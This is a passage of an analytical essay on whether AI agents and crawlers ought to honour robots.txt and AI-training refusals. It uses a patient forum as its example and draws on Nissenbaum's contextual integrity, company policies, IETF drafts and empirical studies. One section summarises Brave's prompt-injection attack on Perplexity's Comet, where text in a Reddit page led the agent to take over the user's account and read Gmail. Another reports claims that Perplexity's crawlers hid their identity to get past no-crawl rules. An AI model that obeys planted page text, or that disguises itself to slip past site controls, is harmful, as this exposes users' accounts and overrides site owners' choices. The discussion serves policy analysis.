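The summary is a closer case, but the theory favors it on balance. Members wrote the thread for people in her position, and she could read all of it herself. The norm that patients may read the forum to learn about their treatment seems to satisfy even the strict logical version of the theory, which requires a positive norm. But she loses something by not meeting the people who wrote the posts, and the forum may lose a future member.

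The custom model changes the recipient, the amount of information and the terms. It would be a prima facie violation even if the operator had published no file. The woman could try to justify it in the second step by arguing that the model would help patients, which is what the forum is for. But members who learned that their posts were going into models might write less frankly or stop writing, and then the forum would help fewer people. It's hard to know which effect would be larger, and neither the woman nor an agent that works for her is a neutral judge of that.

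### The file as evidence of the members' terms

The members never wrote down all of their terms, so an agent has to infer them from the forum's topic, its posted rules, how members treat one another, and the file. The file is evidence of those terms because the operator reads members' complaints, knows what has caused trouble before, and may lose members by ignoring them. The operator is therefore more likely to refuse training in the file if members object to it than if they don't care.

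How much an agent learns from the refusal depends on how much more likely an operator is to refuse when members object to training than when they don't. Suppose 80% of operators refuse when their members object and 40% refuse when their members don't. An agent that started with even odds should conclude from a refusal that the members are twice as likely to object as not. But if a hosting company puts the same refusal in every customer's file, the two percentages are equal and the agent learns nothing about whether this forum's members object.

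Sometimes the file is more than evidence. If the operator tells members about the policy and they keep posting because of it, the refusal becomes part of the terms on which they share. Nissenbaum's theory allows for this, because the person who authorizes a flow of information need not be the person it is about. A parent can consent for a child, for example, and a judge can issue a warrant. In the same way, "only with the forum's permission" can be a transmission principle.

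Old posts complicate the argument. A member who described her side effects in 2009 had no view about chatbots, so a file from 2026 can't record her wishes about them. The operator's refusal still keeps her post close to the uses she expected, while a permission would add one she had never considered. An agent therefore has more reason to rely on a refusal than on a permission when the content is older than the file.

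Nissenbaum has long criticized "notice and choice", the practice of treating any use of data as acceptable if a website announces it and people can decline. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) calls instead for norms that limit what websites may collect and who they may share it with. If a privacy policy that few people read can't make a bad use acceptable, neither can a permission in robots.txt, which even fewer people read.

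So if a company trains on the forum's posts despite the refusal, it probably breaks the terms on which members wrote them, even if the members never find out. It can't easily plead ignorance, because its software could have found the refusal.

### Consent, reciprocity and scale

Respect for consent is one reason to honor a stated purpose that doesn't depend on inferring a community's norms. A person who agrees to one use has not agreed to others. This reason is strongest when whoever states the purpose also wrote the content, like a novelist who puts a chapter on her own website and refuses AI training. The forum's operator can decide how clients use its server, but it's much less clear that the operator can consent for its members to a new use of their medical histories.

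Reciprocity is another reason to honor the stated purpose. Forum members answer questions partly because others have answered theirs. A search engine copies their threads, but it sends the forum new members, some of whom will answer questions later. A company that trains a chatbot on the threads may send nobody. This argument extends Nissenbaum's notion of reciprocity from information to visitors, credit and money. An operator that allows search but refuses training is offering its pages in return for something, and a client that takes them for training gives nothing back. The argument is weaker against the woman's summary, since she may well join the forum.

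An agent's speed also matters. Suppose the forum has 40,000 posts. If the woman took 30 seconds to copy each one by hand, she would need 333 hours, more than eight working weeks. If each page holds 20 posts and her agent fetches a page every second, it finishes in 33 minutes. The members probably never discussed whether a visitor may copy the whole forum, because hardly anyone would have spent weeks doing it. The effort required protected them without any rule, and an agent removes that protection.

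A full copy can also reveal things that no single post does. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison about a party where a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Later, a guest greets the priest and tells the others that he was the first person to confess to him. Together the two remarks expose the guest as a murderer, though neither does so alone. On the forum, a member may mention her town in one thread, her unusual job in another and her son's age in a third. Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn against assuming that AI can infer everything from everything, but ordinary software can combine those three facts.

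### Site owners and the people their pages describe

Contextual integrity protects the people whom information describes, but a site's owner writes its file and may do so for money. Much web content, such as recipes, describes nobody, and a newspaper that refuses AI training may simply want a license fee. The theory gives an agent little reason to comply in those cases, so the argument for honoring the refusal has to rest on consent, reciprocity and whatever the law requires.

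Even on the patient forum, the operator might refuse training only to sell the posts to one company at a higher price. Its refusal would then be poor evidence of what members want. A defender can reply that the motive matters less than the effect. A clinic that keeps its records confidential only because it fears lawsuits still protects its patients. Similarly, the operator's refusal keeps members' posts out of the models of every company that respects it.

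This reply works for refusals but fails for permissions. Once the operator finds a buyer, it may replace its refusal with a permission, and the members will have had no say in either. An agent handling personal stories therefore has reason to respect a refusal whatever the operator's motive, and to consider what the people described would expect before relying on a permission. This approach disadvantages a member who wants her posts to help train a medical model, although she can still give the developers copies herself.

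Nissenbaum similarly warned in 2011 that treating the internet as mainly commercial limits what people demand from privacy. The forum's members are there to help one another with an illness, even if it carries advertising. Their norms come from that activity and would be much the same if a charity ran the forum.

### When the file and the norms disagree

A context's norms may forbid something that the file allows. Suppose an insurer asks its agent to find forum posts in which a claimant admits to skipping her medication. The agent would select a page and return a link, which looks like search. The forum's operator allows search in the file's Content-Usage line, which has no field for who is asking. But members wrote for other patients, and hardly any of them would accept an insurer using their stories to reject a claim.

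A file can also forbid a use that the forum's norms seem to allow. Suppose the operator refuses AI Use altogether, and a member asks her agent to summarize forty replies to her own question. The people who replied were writing to her, and she wants the information for the reason they gave it.

Even though the agent has to work out the norms anyway, the file is useful if the agent treats refusals and permissions differently. In the logic, a refusal adds a negative norm, while a permission leaves the other negative norms in place. The insurer's agent has the operator's permission to search, but it still violates the members' norm against passing their stories to insurers. The forty replies themselves show whom they were for, which is better evidence than the file. When the operator refused AI Use, it probably had companies in mind, not a member reading her own mail.

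Letting agents make many exceptions like this would be risky, though. The user is in the conversation and the members aren't, so an agent that relies on its own reading of the norms may tend to conclude that they allow whatever its user needs. Researchers have begun to test the separate question of whether language models can read norms well enough. The norms may also be unfair. Nissenbaum concedes to her critics that some practices may have become established because they suit powerful people, and on a forum the operator has more power than the members.

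The harm from a mistake also depends on the request. The member spends a while reading the forty replies herself if the agent wrongly declines to summarize them. But if it wrongly trains a model on the whole archive and she shares the model, the members have no practical way to get their stories back.

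## The case that an agent may read whatever its user may read

Suppose a patient forum lets anyone read its threads. A woman with a new prescription can open them in Chrome, which doesn't check robots.txt before showing a page. Perplexity and Google, among others, think an AI agent fetching the same page for her doesn't need to check it either. On this view, software that acts on one person's request is that person's tool, like a browser or a screen reader, and rules for crawlers don't apply to it.

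### The browser analogy

Perplexity defended this view in August 2025, after Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare accused it, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, of hiding its identity from sites that blocked it. Perplexity answered that Cloudflare had mistaken an assistant for a crawler, and that its agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" (quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*). If somebody asks for recent reviews of a restaurant, for example, the assistant fetches some and summarizes them, according to Montti's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*. The broadest version of the company's view, given by Fast Company Middle East, is that its agents should be able to reach anything their human operator could.

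The argument relies on a principle that most people accept elsewhere, that someone who may do a thing herself may usually do it with a tool or a helper. If she may read a notice board, she may also photograph it or send a friend to copy it down. On this view, fetching a thread with an agent is another way for the woman to read a forum she may already read.

Web engineers have long called browsers "user agents" for a similar reason, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is drafting a definition that includes AI. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft that W3C has not endorsed, defines a user agent as any software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user, including generative AI systems that summarize pages or act on them. Under the draft, a user agent should put its user first when the user's interests conflict with someone else's, and it may choose which technical specifications to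 follow with that aim in mind.

### What four companies say about robots.txt

The companies that run these fetchers disagree about whether a user's request exempts them from the file.

| Client | Stated policy on robots.txt | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | rules "may not apply" | a user initiated the action |
| Perplexity-User | generally ignores the file | a user initiated the action |
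| Google's user-triggered fetchers | generally ignore the file | a user requested the fetch |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | respects the file | site owners should have a choice |

OpenAI's documentation once offered site owners robots.txt tags for all three of the clients it then listed. On December 9, 2025, OpenAI changed that sentence to mention only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, and added that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. This was probably more than a clarification, since Corral and colleagues had found a few months earlier that ChatGPT-User stopped when a site's robots.txt disallowed it. A site owner can't tell from "may not apply" whether a rule naming ChatGPT-User ever has any effect.

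Perplexity's policy, as Search Engine Journal reports it, is close to Google's, and Perplexity has cited Google's fetchers as a precedent. Montti thinks the comparison is imperfect because, as he understands them, Google's fetchers do jobs such as reading a page aloud or verifying who owns a site. Google's exemption covers more than those jobs, though. It seems obvious for the link previews in Google Messages, but it also applies to NotebookLM and, since March 20, 2026, to Google-Agent, a browser agent that can fill in a form.

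Anthropic runs the same kind of assistant without claiming the exemption, and says its bots don't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep out automated visitors. When a site refuses Claude-User, the user has to open the page herself. Most other companies' fetchers ignore the file, so Fox advises sites that want to block them to do so at the server.

### Accessibility

Google Read Aloud fetches a page when a user asks and reads it out in a synthetic voice. Suppose a small site uses robots.txt to disallow all automated clients because crawlers keep slowing it down. If Read Aloud obeyed the file, people who depend on the service would lose access to the site while everyone else could still read it, which the site's owner almost certainly didn't intend.

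AI assistants extend the same help to more people. A forum member whose illness leaves her too tired to get through forty replies may still be able to read a summary. The forum can't tell from a request whether the person behind it is disabled. If sites admitted agents only for disabled users, she would have to disclose her illness to each one she wanted to read. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as holding that people who browse with assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission".

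An accessibility agent might have to ignore a label that marks data as sensitive in order to do its job. A participant made this point at a session on agentic browsing, whose minutes W3C (2025) published, during a discussion of hints that pages could include for agents. For instance, a blind customer who asks for her bank balance wants the agent to read out the figure that the bank has marked as sensitive.

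This is the strongest support for the position, but it justifies only converting a page into a form the user can take in, not keeping a copy afterwards for another purpose.

### The freedom to choose one's tools

Educated Guesswork places AI agents in a much older dispute between websites and their visitors. Many sites want the browser to display a page exactly as they designed it, while many visitors want it to help them block advertisements, translate the text or change the colors. The blog's author, who used to work at Mozilla, sides with the visitors and regards an agent as another browser feature. Executives have long had personal assistants to book travel and do clerical work, and an agent gives something similar to people who can't afford to hire anyone.

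Sites sometimes have selfish reasons to object to agents. Many Amazon searches return "sponsored" products, which appear near the top because sellers paid for the position. An agent can skip them and rank everything by what the shopper asked for, which helps the shopper but hurts Amazon's advertising revenue. (Amazon has sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, although Amazon's stated concerns include security and Comet's failure to identify itself.) If agents had to obey every refusal, a store could stop them from comparing its prices, and a site could block tools that remove its advertising.

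Browsers have already faced this problem. Sites used to withhold features from browsers they didn't recognize, so new browsers imitated old ones. Chrome's identification string therefore also contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari". Vivaldi, a smaller browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly identifies itself as Chrome.

An AI client that identifies itself truthfully can be penalized for it in the same way. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports that, in a few informal tests in September 2026, CNN returned an error to Claude and a normal page to an ordinary request. CNN may have had a good reason. A user can also lose access to a page because of a decision by her own tool's maker. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checked a blocklist that Anthropic maintains and refused to fetch pages from Reddit, the BBC and The Economist before contacting those sites.

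The danger of discrimination is a good reason for an agent not to obey every rule that excludes agents as such, but a much weaker reason to ignore a refusal of training. The forum's `train-ai=n` doesn't stop anybody from comparing prices, enlarging the text or blocking an advertisement. A refusal of AI Use is a harder case because it could keep out both a training company's chatbot and a tired patient's reading aid.

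### What browsers owe to websites

The blog supports its view with a 2020 statement, *The Internet is for End Users*, but its author, Mark Nottingham, doubts that AI agents have earned the comparison with browsers. In *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* (2026), he argues that a browser represents its user but also balances her interests against those of the sites she visits. Users want accessibility tools and don't want sites to track them. Sites want their pages to display predictably and need some idea of how people use them. In a process Nottingham compares to collective bargaining, browser makers and others settle these conflicts in public, through standards bodies, and the result applies to everybody.

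Nobody has struck such a bargain for AI agents. Site owners know roughly what Chrome will do with a page, but they don't know whether an agent will answer one question and discard the text, or store it and republish it. If Nottingham is right, companies that compare agents to browsers are claiming a browser's freedom without the limits that made site owners willing to grant it.

A defender can answer that the limits are being developed. W3C proposes that user agents owe their users protection, honesty and loyalty, but its draft is explicit that a user agent serves only its user. The passage most useful to websites allows a user agent to help its user make a credible commitment to a page in return for the page's services, and doesn't treat keeping that commitment as disloyal. For example, an agent could promise the forum that it will use a thread to answer one question and then delete its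 copy. This would limit what the thread is used for while still giving the woman her answer.

### One request and many pages

Google describes a fetcher as a program that typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. An agent looking for the best thread about side effects may open a dozen threads, and the woman doesn't choose them or know in advance how many it will open. In an announcement that Willison quoted in 2025, Anthropic told users that Claude adjusts how deeply it searches depending on the question.

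Suppose 500 people a day send agents to the forum, and each agent opens twelve threads where a person would have opened three. The forum then serves 6,000 pages instead of 1,500 for the same number of people. A defender can reply that people also open tabs they barely glance at. If the load is the problem, the forum can limit how many pages any visitor, human or agent, may fetch per minute.

This reply works well for a dozen pages but gets weaker as the number grows, because the user's request explains less about why the software fetched any particular page.

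### What the company keeps

The company that runs the woman's agent usually receives the threads too, and it could keep them or train on them. Perplexity has said that it doesn't keep or train on the pages it fetches for users. OpenAI says that it doesn't train its foundation models on data collected by OAI-AdsBot, but its description of ChatGPT-User has no similar statement.

Educated Guesswork points out that the company behind an agentic browser could also start fetches without waiting for the user, because nothing in the browser's design prevents it. The company could send the browser instructions directly and use her computer and logins to visit sites she never asked about, and the traffic would look like hers.

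Defenders can accept all this and keep their position. Training is a separate act that the company performs for its own benefit, and the woman's freedom to read a thread doesn't give the company any right to train on it. An agent also doesn't have to send pages to anyone, since a smaller model could run on her laptop. This reply is convincing, but defenders who make it concede that the forum can allow one use of a page and refuse another, and that the refusal still applies after a user has asked for the page.

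It also leaves the forum relying on the company's word. PPC Land (2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed a signal in July 2026 for what a bot may keep. The signal's strictest level, "immediate", lets a bot interact with a page but not store or reuse anything. An agent that kept to this level would be much more like a browser.

An agent that acts as its user's instrument should also serve that user's interests. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer agents toward the developers' own interests, and that no rule currently requires them to disclose the conflict. If a shopping agent favors stores that pay its developer, a store has less reason to treat the agent as though it were the customer.

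### Pages that nobody sees

According to Anthropic, Claude's browser in the Cowork app can read and work on websites while its user does something else. If the forum pays for its server with advertisements, no person might see them when an agent visits. Cloudflare announced that from September 15, 2026, it would block agents by default from pages with advertising on websites that newly sign up for its service. It reasons that an advertisement shows the site's owner wanted a person to see the page.

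But readers never promised to look at ads, and millions of people block them. Educated Guesswork warns that if a site's terms can dictate which agents people use, they can also forbid browsers with built-in ad blockers. These points fairly answer any claim that the forum has a right to people's attention.

But an agent may harm the forum more than an ad blocker does, because the agent's user can read a summary without visiting the forum or learning which one it came from. The agent can easily reduce this harm by naming the forum and linking to the thread.

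### Agents that act

Unlike a screen reader, a browser agent can send email, and a stranger may be able to make it do so through prompt injection, which means placing text in a page so that an AI system takes it for an instruction. The browser maker Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet. The user only asked for a summary of a Reddit page, and the attacker gained control of the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from the user's Gmail. A screen reader would only have read the malicious text aloud. Nottingham made a similar point at the W3C session, saying that people trust browsers partly because they are deterministic, and that agents are different.

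Educated Guesswork replies that ordinary browsers have security holes too, some with equally bad consequences, and asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix them. It acknowledges that nobody has a complete defense against prompt injection. Still, the main victim in the Comet attack was the user, and whether to take that risk is largely up to her.

She can't accept risks for other people, though. If her agent joins the forum and posts under her name, members may confide in it because they believe it is another patient. The freedom to read a page doesn't settle whether an agent may write on it, so the position is much easier to defend if it covers only reading.

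### The three requests to the forum

The position clearly supports the woman's first request, for a link, and her second, for a summary of one long thread. She may read the thread, and the agent gives her its contents in a shorter form at her request. The operator hasn't addressed this use, but on this view she doesn't need separate permission to read with an agent.

The argument from the members' expectations also favored the summary, but the two arguments lead to different conclusions about the insurer that wants to find a claimant's posts about skipping her medication. Anyone may open those threads, including the insurer's staff, so if an agent may read whatever its user may read, the insurer's agent may read them too. A defender can say that the wrong is in what the insurer does next, which would be equally wrong if an employee had done the search by hand. But then the agent needs another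 principle for deciding when to refuse, because the browser analogy doesn't supply one.

Whether this argument covers her third request, to collect every post and fine-tune a model, depends on what counts as acting on a user's request. She did ask for all 40,000 posts, but by the companies' own descriptions, the task looks more like crawling than browsing. Perplexity defends fetching something specific and using it immediately to answer a question, while her agent would be gathering an archive for later. OpenAI says it doesn't use ChatGPT-User to crawl the web automatically.

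Calling the agent her instrument doesn't justify ignoring the forum's refusal of training either. If she spent eight weeks copying the posts by hand, she would still be training a model on a forum that had asked people not to. Perhaps a private person with a laptop may disregard that request, but then she may do so with or without an agent, and she needs a reason unrelated to browsers.

A request between the last two is harder to classify. Suppose she asks how many members taking her drug report dizziness, and the agent reads all 300 threads that mention it, gives her a figure and deletes the text. The traffic resembles a small crawl. But she is waiting for the answer, every page is relevant to it, and she could have done the same reading herself over a few long evenings. The position probably covers this request, as long as the agent fetches the pages slowly enough not to burden the forum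 and actually deletes the text.

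## The case that some purposes outweigh a site's preference

Suppose the patient forum refuses all AI training, and a drug-safety agency wants to train a model on its threads to flag side effects that no doctor has reported. The agency can't call this browsing, because it wants every relevant thread and no user is waiting for an answer. It could treat the refusal as a request and weigh it against the interests of patients whom an early warning might protect. Archivists, scholars, journalists and people who build tools for disabled readers argue similarly. They accept that a site's preference matters but deny that it always outweighs their work.

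### How the IETF draft lost its list of reasons

In September 2025, the IETF's draft vocabulary fairly directly supported the view that some purposes outweigh a site's preference. Keller and Thomson wrote that a recipient could ignore a preference because of an agreement, because of the law, or at its own discretion where "widely recognized priorities" justified it. Section 3.2 listed eight such priorities: free expression, safety, education, scholarship, research, preservation, interoperability and accessibility. In their examples, a university might ignore a preference against AI training so that its scholars could develop research tools, and a website that accepts uploads might ignore a preference against automated processing so that it could detect harmful material.

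According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), the working group argued about the list. One participant wanted to keep it because libraries and universities avoid legal risk and might otherwise give up legitimate work. Another wanted to turn the reasons into formal exclusions, so that the group would not have to protect research or accessibility separately in every category. A third objected that the group had no mandate to write such exceptions. Others thought a paragraph about past practice relied too much on American ideas such as fair use. Participants mostly agreed that the text should neither grant a license nor take away exceptions the law already provides.

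Within two weeks, Keller and Thomson had cut the list to one sentence acknowledging that other considerations might take precedence over a preference, especially in the public interest. In August, they removed that sentence too. The current version leaves each recipient "a choice whether to follow those preferences", and Keller and Thomson take no view on which purposes would justify either choice.

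The agency is as free under the current text as it was under the old one, but it has less explicit wording to justify its decisions. A cautious university lawyer could have cited the word "research" in the earlier draft standard, but the current text contains only a general statement that recipients may choose.

The categories have also become narrower, so the change matters less than it seems. Three of the four original examples concerned a refusal of Automated Processing, which included almost any analysis by software. The editors have since dropped that category, and the current AI Training category does not cover the agency's classifier. The agency therefore needs an exception only if the forum uses a broader format, such as Cloudflare's. Some accessibility tools may still need one, since a refusal of AI Use can apply to them.

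### The Internet Archive's policy on robots.txt

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves web pages and displays old copies in its Wayback Machine, has practiced this kind of discretion for years. Its *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) explains that many site owners write their files with search engines in mind. For example, a recipe site may exclude the print version of each recipe to keep duplicates out of search results, but an archive wants the duplicates too because it is trying to save the whole site.

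When a business closed and somebody else took over its web address, the new owner often posted a file that excluded every crawler. The Internet Archive applied the new file to its old copies of the site too, so the site's entire history disappeared from the Wayback Machine. People complained almost daily, and some had lost access to archived copies of sites they had made themselves.

By April 2017, the Internet Archive had stopped consulting robots.txt on US government and military sites, and it planned to do the same more widely. It continued to answer removal requests sent by email. By 2021 it was archiving other pages that robots.txt blocked, according to an update to *The googlebot monopoly*.

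Brewster Kahle, who founded the Archive, thinks many files don't reflect their owners' wishes. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, Kahle (2025) describes technicians who add a rule to deal with a temporary problem and never remove it. One such rule kept crawlers away from public-domain material on the Library of Congress website. The rule was not the Library's policy, but a deputy librarian tried repeatedly to remove it and couldn't.

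In most of these cases, nobody with a say in the matter had a preference about archiving, so the cases do not show that preservation outweighs a site's preference. They give an AI agent reason to doubt an old, general rule, but that reason applies poorly to the newer signals, because an owner who writes `train-ai=n` was probably thinking about AI training.

Government sites are different because their preference may be real. A ministry may want people to forget an embarrassing page, but the public still has a good claim to the record. The Archive's Mark Graham commented under the post that information governments publish on public websites should be preserved.

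Some site owners who commented on the post had good reasons for their rules. One ran a volunteer service on donated hardware and used robots.txt to keep crawlers off pages that took a lot of computing power to generate. He would have admitted a crawler that slowed down when his server did. Another kept a résumé with his phone number on a personal site. A third had meant his sites to be temporary and had explicitly told crawlers not to archive them. The Archive's email address helps such people only if they know that the Archive has copies of their pages.

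The archivist's blog inkdroid (2017) accepted a special standard for governments but pointed out that most people who publish on the web are not powerful. It urged the Archive to keep something like a contract with them, partly because the Archive might one day close and sell its collection to a private company. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI developers have already taken training data from nonprofit archives, even without such a sale. An exception for preservation can therefore supply training data unless the archive also limits what others do with its copies.

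### Readers, researchers and the bargain of the open web

Publishers and AI companies have dominated the debate over these signals. In *AI Preferences Signaling*, an Internet-Draft that has no official status and expired in May 2026, Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) argue on behalf of everyone else. They worry that site operators will refuse uses they have no legal right to control, such as quoting facts, copying public-domain books or mining text where copyright law permits it. A large company can pay lawyers to find out which refusals it may ignore, but a graduate student or a small open-source project may give up.

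They also point out that a platform's file may govern the work of millions of people who had no part in writing the file. For example, an organization that hosts a digital dictionary could block all AI systems from using it, even though the language's speakers might want models that help keep the language alive. The same reasoning applies to a member of the patient forum who wants her posts to contribute to medical research.

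Badii and colleagues conclude that people should be able to use ordinary AI tools for any lawful activity, "regardless of preferences to the contrary". Their examples support a much narrower conclusion. An insurer that searches the forum for claimants who skipped their medication may also be acting lawfully, but the examples of blind readers and endangered languages don't justify letting its agent ignore the forum's preference. Those examples are persuasive because of what the people in them are trying to do, so the exception should depend on the purpose of the use and not just its legality.

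One participant at the April 2026 meeting made a more general argument, suggesting that trying to control how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of publishing on the open web. On this view, publishers gain readers and links, and in return give up control over what those readers do with the page. A critic may quote a restaurant's menu to make fun of it, and a historian may count how often newspapers used a certain word. Neither asks permission, and the web would be worse if they had to.

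Publishers see the bargain differently, since many published to get visitors. At the same meeting, participants cited data suggesting that AI systems which retrieve pages to answer questions are replacing search traffic, with serious effects on small publishers. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduce daily traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. An AI company that keeps visitors for itself has changed the bargain at least as much as a publisher that refuses to let its pages be used for training.

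The bargain is therefore a better defense for the historian, who takes no readers from the newspapers, than for a company whose chatbot answers questions in the newspapers' place. It is a poor defense for anyone who wants the forum's posts, because the members wrote to help other patients, not to build an audience. By Nissenbaum's account, the norms of that exchange still apply.

### What refusals cost AI developers

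The case for exceptions would be stronger if refusals prevented a great deal of useful work. Longpre and colleagues measured how much text refusals affect by auditing 14,000 web domains that had contributed to three public training datasets. They collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt from January 2016 to April 2024, and counted a site's text as restricted if the file completely barred at least one of several AI developers or web archives.

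The restricted share of the text in the datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose in a year from less than 3% to between 20% and 33%.

Site owners did not treat all crawlers alike, however. For the largest sites in C4, one of the three datasets, the audit found the following:

| Crawler's operator | Share of text it may not crawl |
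|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI crawler) | 9.8% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google (search crawler) | 1.0% |

Academic researchers depend heavily on Common Crawl, so rules aimed at AI companies were also depriving them of material. But few site owners had blocked the Internet Archive, so an exception for archiving would override far fewer refusals than an exception for AI training.

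More recent figures count sites instead of text, so they can't extend the earlier series. *When Search Eats the Web* reports that about 25% of the thousand most popular sites and 10% of the top million restrict AI crawlers, so the restrictions still appear to be concentrated among the most popular sites.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether losing this text makes models worse. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site whose robots.txt, as of January 2025, barred at least one AI crawler on their list, which cut the collection by 8%. They then trained one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the full collection and another on what was left.

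On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8 and the model trained with them averaged 42.5, which is no real difference. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news sites, to simulate a future in which every news publisher refuses, the average was 42.6. But the models trained without refused pages did worse on facts drawn from tables and lists, and were easier to mislead with deliberately altered facts.

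Medicine was the main exception. When, near the end of a long training run, Fan and colleagues added back medical pages whose sites had refused crawling, the model's score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on one set of biomedical questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set about public health and science. A much shorter run showed no clear gain. The researchers recommend that developers comply with robots.txt but leave open whether larger models would lose more by complying.

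Complying may also have had little downside because some of the refused text remained in the data. Other websites republish newspaper articles, and the researchers' filter didn't catch the copies, so a developer can follow every file it finds and still train on articles whose publisher has refused. The share of documents that shared a 50-token run with *New York Times* pages fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

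These results weaken any claim that general progress in AI justifies ignoring refusals, at least for models of this size. Medical researchers have a somewhat better claim, and the drug-safety agency's may be better still, because the agency wants patients' own reports of side effects, which may not exist anywhere else. General tests of medical knowledge can't measure the value of those reports.

### What refusals cost publishers and readers

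Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a publisher's readership. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied 30 newspaper sites, most of which began blocking AI crawlers at different times from mid-2023. It compared traffic at sites that had started blocking with traffic at sites that had not, using data from before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. The first version estimated that blocking reduced total traffic by 23% and visits from real people by 14%. A revised analysis estimated a loss of about 7% in the first six weeks, with similar results from three sources of traffic data.

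After about 20 weeks, the revised estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss was also concentrated among the 50 largest news sites, and the researchers found no loss among sites ranked 101st to 500th. Zhao and Berman suspect that chatbots mention a newspaper less often once it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting it.

The study counted a newspaper as blocking if it barred any generative AI crawler, so it can't separate the effect of refusing training from the effect of disappearing from AI answers. A newspaper that refuses only training might lose no readers. Even if it does lose some, an AI company isn't entitled to overrule its decision, because businesses may make choices that lose them customers.

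Readers might also suffer if reliable sites refuse AI companies and unreliable ones don't. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing this had risen from 23% in September 2023.

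The gap is much smaller for outright blocking, where a server refuses to send the page. About a quarter of the sites in each group appeared to block requests labeled as coming from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. So a crawler that ignored robots.txt would get more news from reputable sites, but many of those sites would still block it.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not look at what AI companies train on, and a company can leave misinformation out of its data even if the site publishing it allows crawling. Their worry still fits the finding that models trained without refused pages were easier to fool. But a newspaper doesn't owe AI companies its articles just because less honest sites give theirs away.

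### Self-interest, consent and licensing

The danger is that whoever wants the data also decides whether the purpose is important enough to outweigh the site's preference. "Research" can describe a student counting words in old newspapers or a company building its next chatbot. A purpose can also change, even if it was sincere at first. Participants at the April meeting worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for a purpose that doesn't involve generating content and later uses it to generate content.

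A large loss to the developer doesn't cancel a refusal either. Suppose the refused medical pages had improved test scores by 20 points instead of two. The pages would be more valuable, but the people who wrote them still wouldn't have agreed. In the same way, a patient can decline to join a drug trial even if her results would be especially useful.

Nissenbaum's theory allows a purpose to override consent in some cases, as when doctors report certain diseases. The drug-safety agency can make a similar argument, since warning patients about side effects is close to what the forum is for, but the maker of a general chatbot can't. However, a public rule sets which diseases doctors report, whereas an organization that declines to follow a signal on its own authority has no such check.

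Licensing is often better than an exception. An agreement would probably take precedence over the file, so the agency could ask the forum's operator for one. If the operator agrees, nobody has to decide whose purpose matters more, though the operator still can't consent on behalf of its members.

Asking a site for permission doesn't always work. A scholar who studies 100,000 websites can't negotiate with each of them, and the owner of an abandoned site may never reply. A company is also unlikely to license its pages to a reporter who is investigating it. This last case is perhaps the best argument for having any exceptions, because without one the company could block the investigation by refusing to let the reporter use its pages.

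### What a principled exception would need

An organization that declines to follow a site's signal should first state its purpose narrowly enough to exclude some uses. "Medical research" excludes very little, but "training a classifier to flag unreported side effects of this drug, and using it for nothing else" would let outsiders notice if the organization later turned the model into a product.

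It should also collect no more than the purpose requires. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues fetched only what they needed, which was each site's robots.txt and the server's response to a homepage request. The agency needs posts that mention the drug, not members' nicknames or their threads about marriage, and it could delete its copies once it has trained and checked the model. An accessibility tool that keeps no copies already meets this requirement.

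Finally, the organization should be open about its decision. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for institutions that build their own web collections, offers a workable model. If robots.txt blocks a page, Archive-It advises institutions to contact the site's owner and provide the crawler's name and network addresses. If that isn't an option, the institution can turn on a setting that ignores the file. An organization could go further by telling people how to object and by publishing its reasons, which probably aren't good if it would be embarrassed to publish them.

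A reporter can't always announce a search in advance. If she suspects that a drug company is paying people to pose as patients and praise its product on the forum, telling the forum her plan might lead them to delete their posts. She could instead have an editor approve the search beforehand, read only the threads about that product, and explain in her article how she got the material.

The woman who wants to fine-tune a model on the forum has a specific purpose close to the forum's own. But her plan involves copying all 40,000 posts, and she can easily write to the operator first. If the operator says no, she loses a convenient tool but can still read the forum. But patients who have never visited the forum may go on taking a drug that harms them if the operator refuses the drug-safety agency. The agency would then have a serious case for going ahead, provided it makes that case in public.

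## What crawlers and assistants do when a file says no

The patient forum's refusal of AI training protects its members only if the companies that fetch its pages comply with it. Researchers can partly check whether companies comply, because a server can log every request it receives, including requests for robots.txt. So far they have mostly tested the older kind of refusal, which tells crawlers not to fetch a page without mentioning a purpose.

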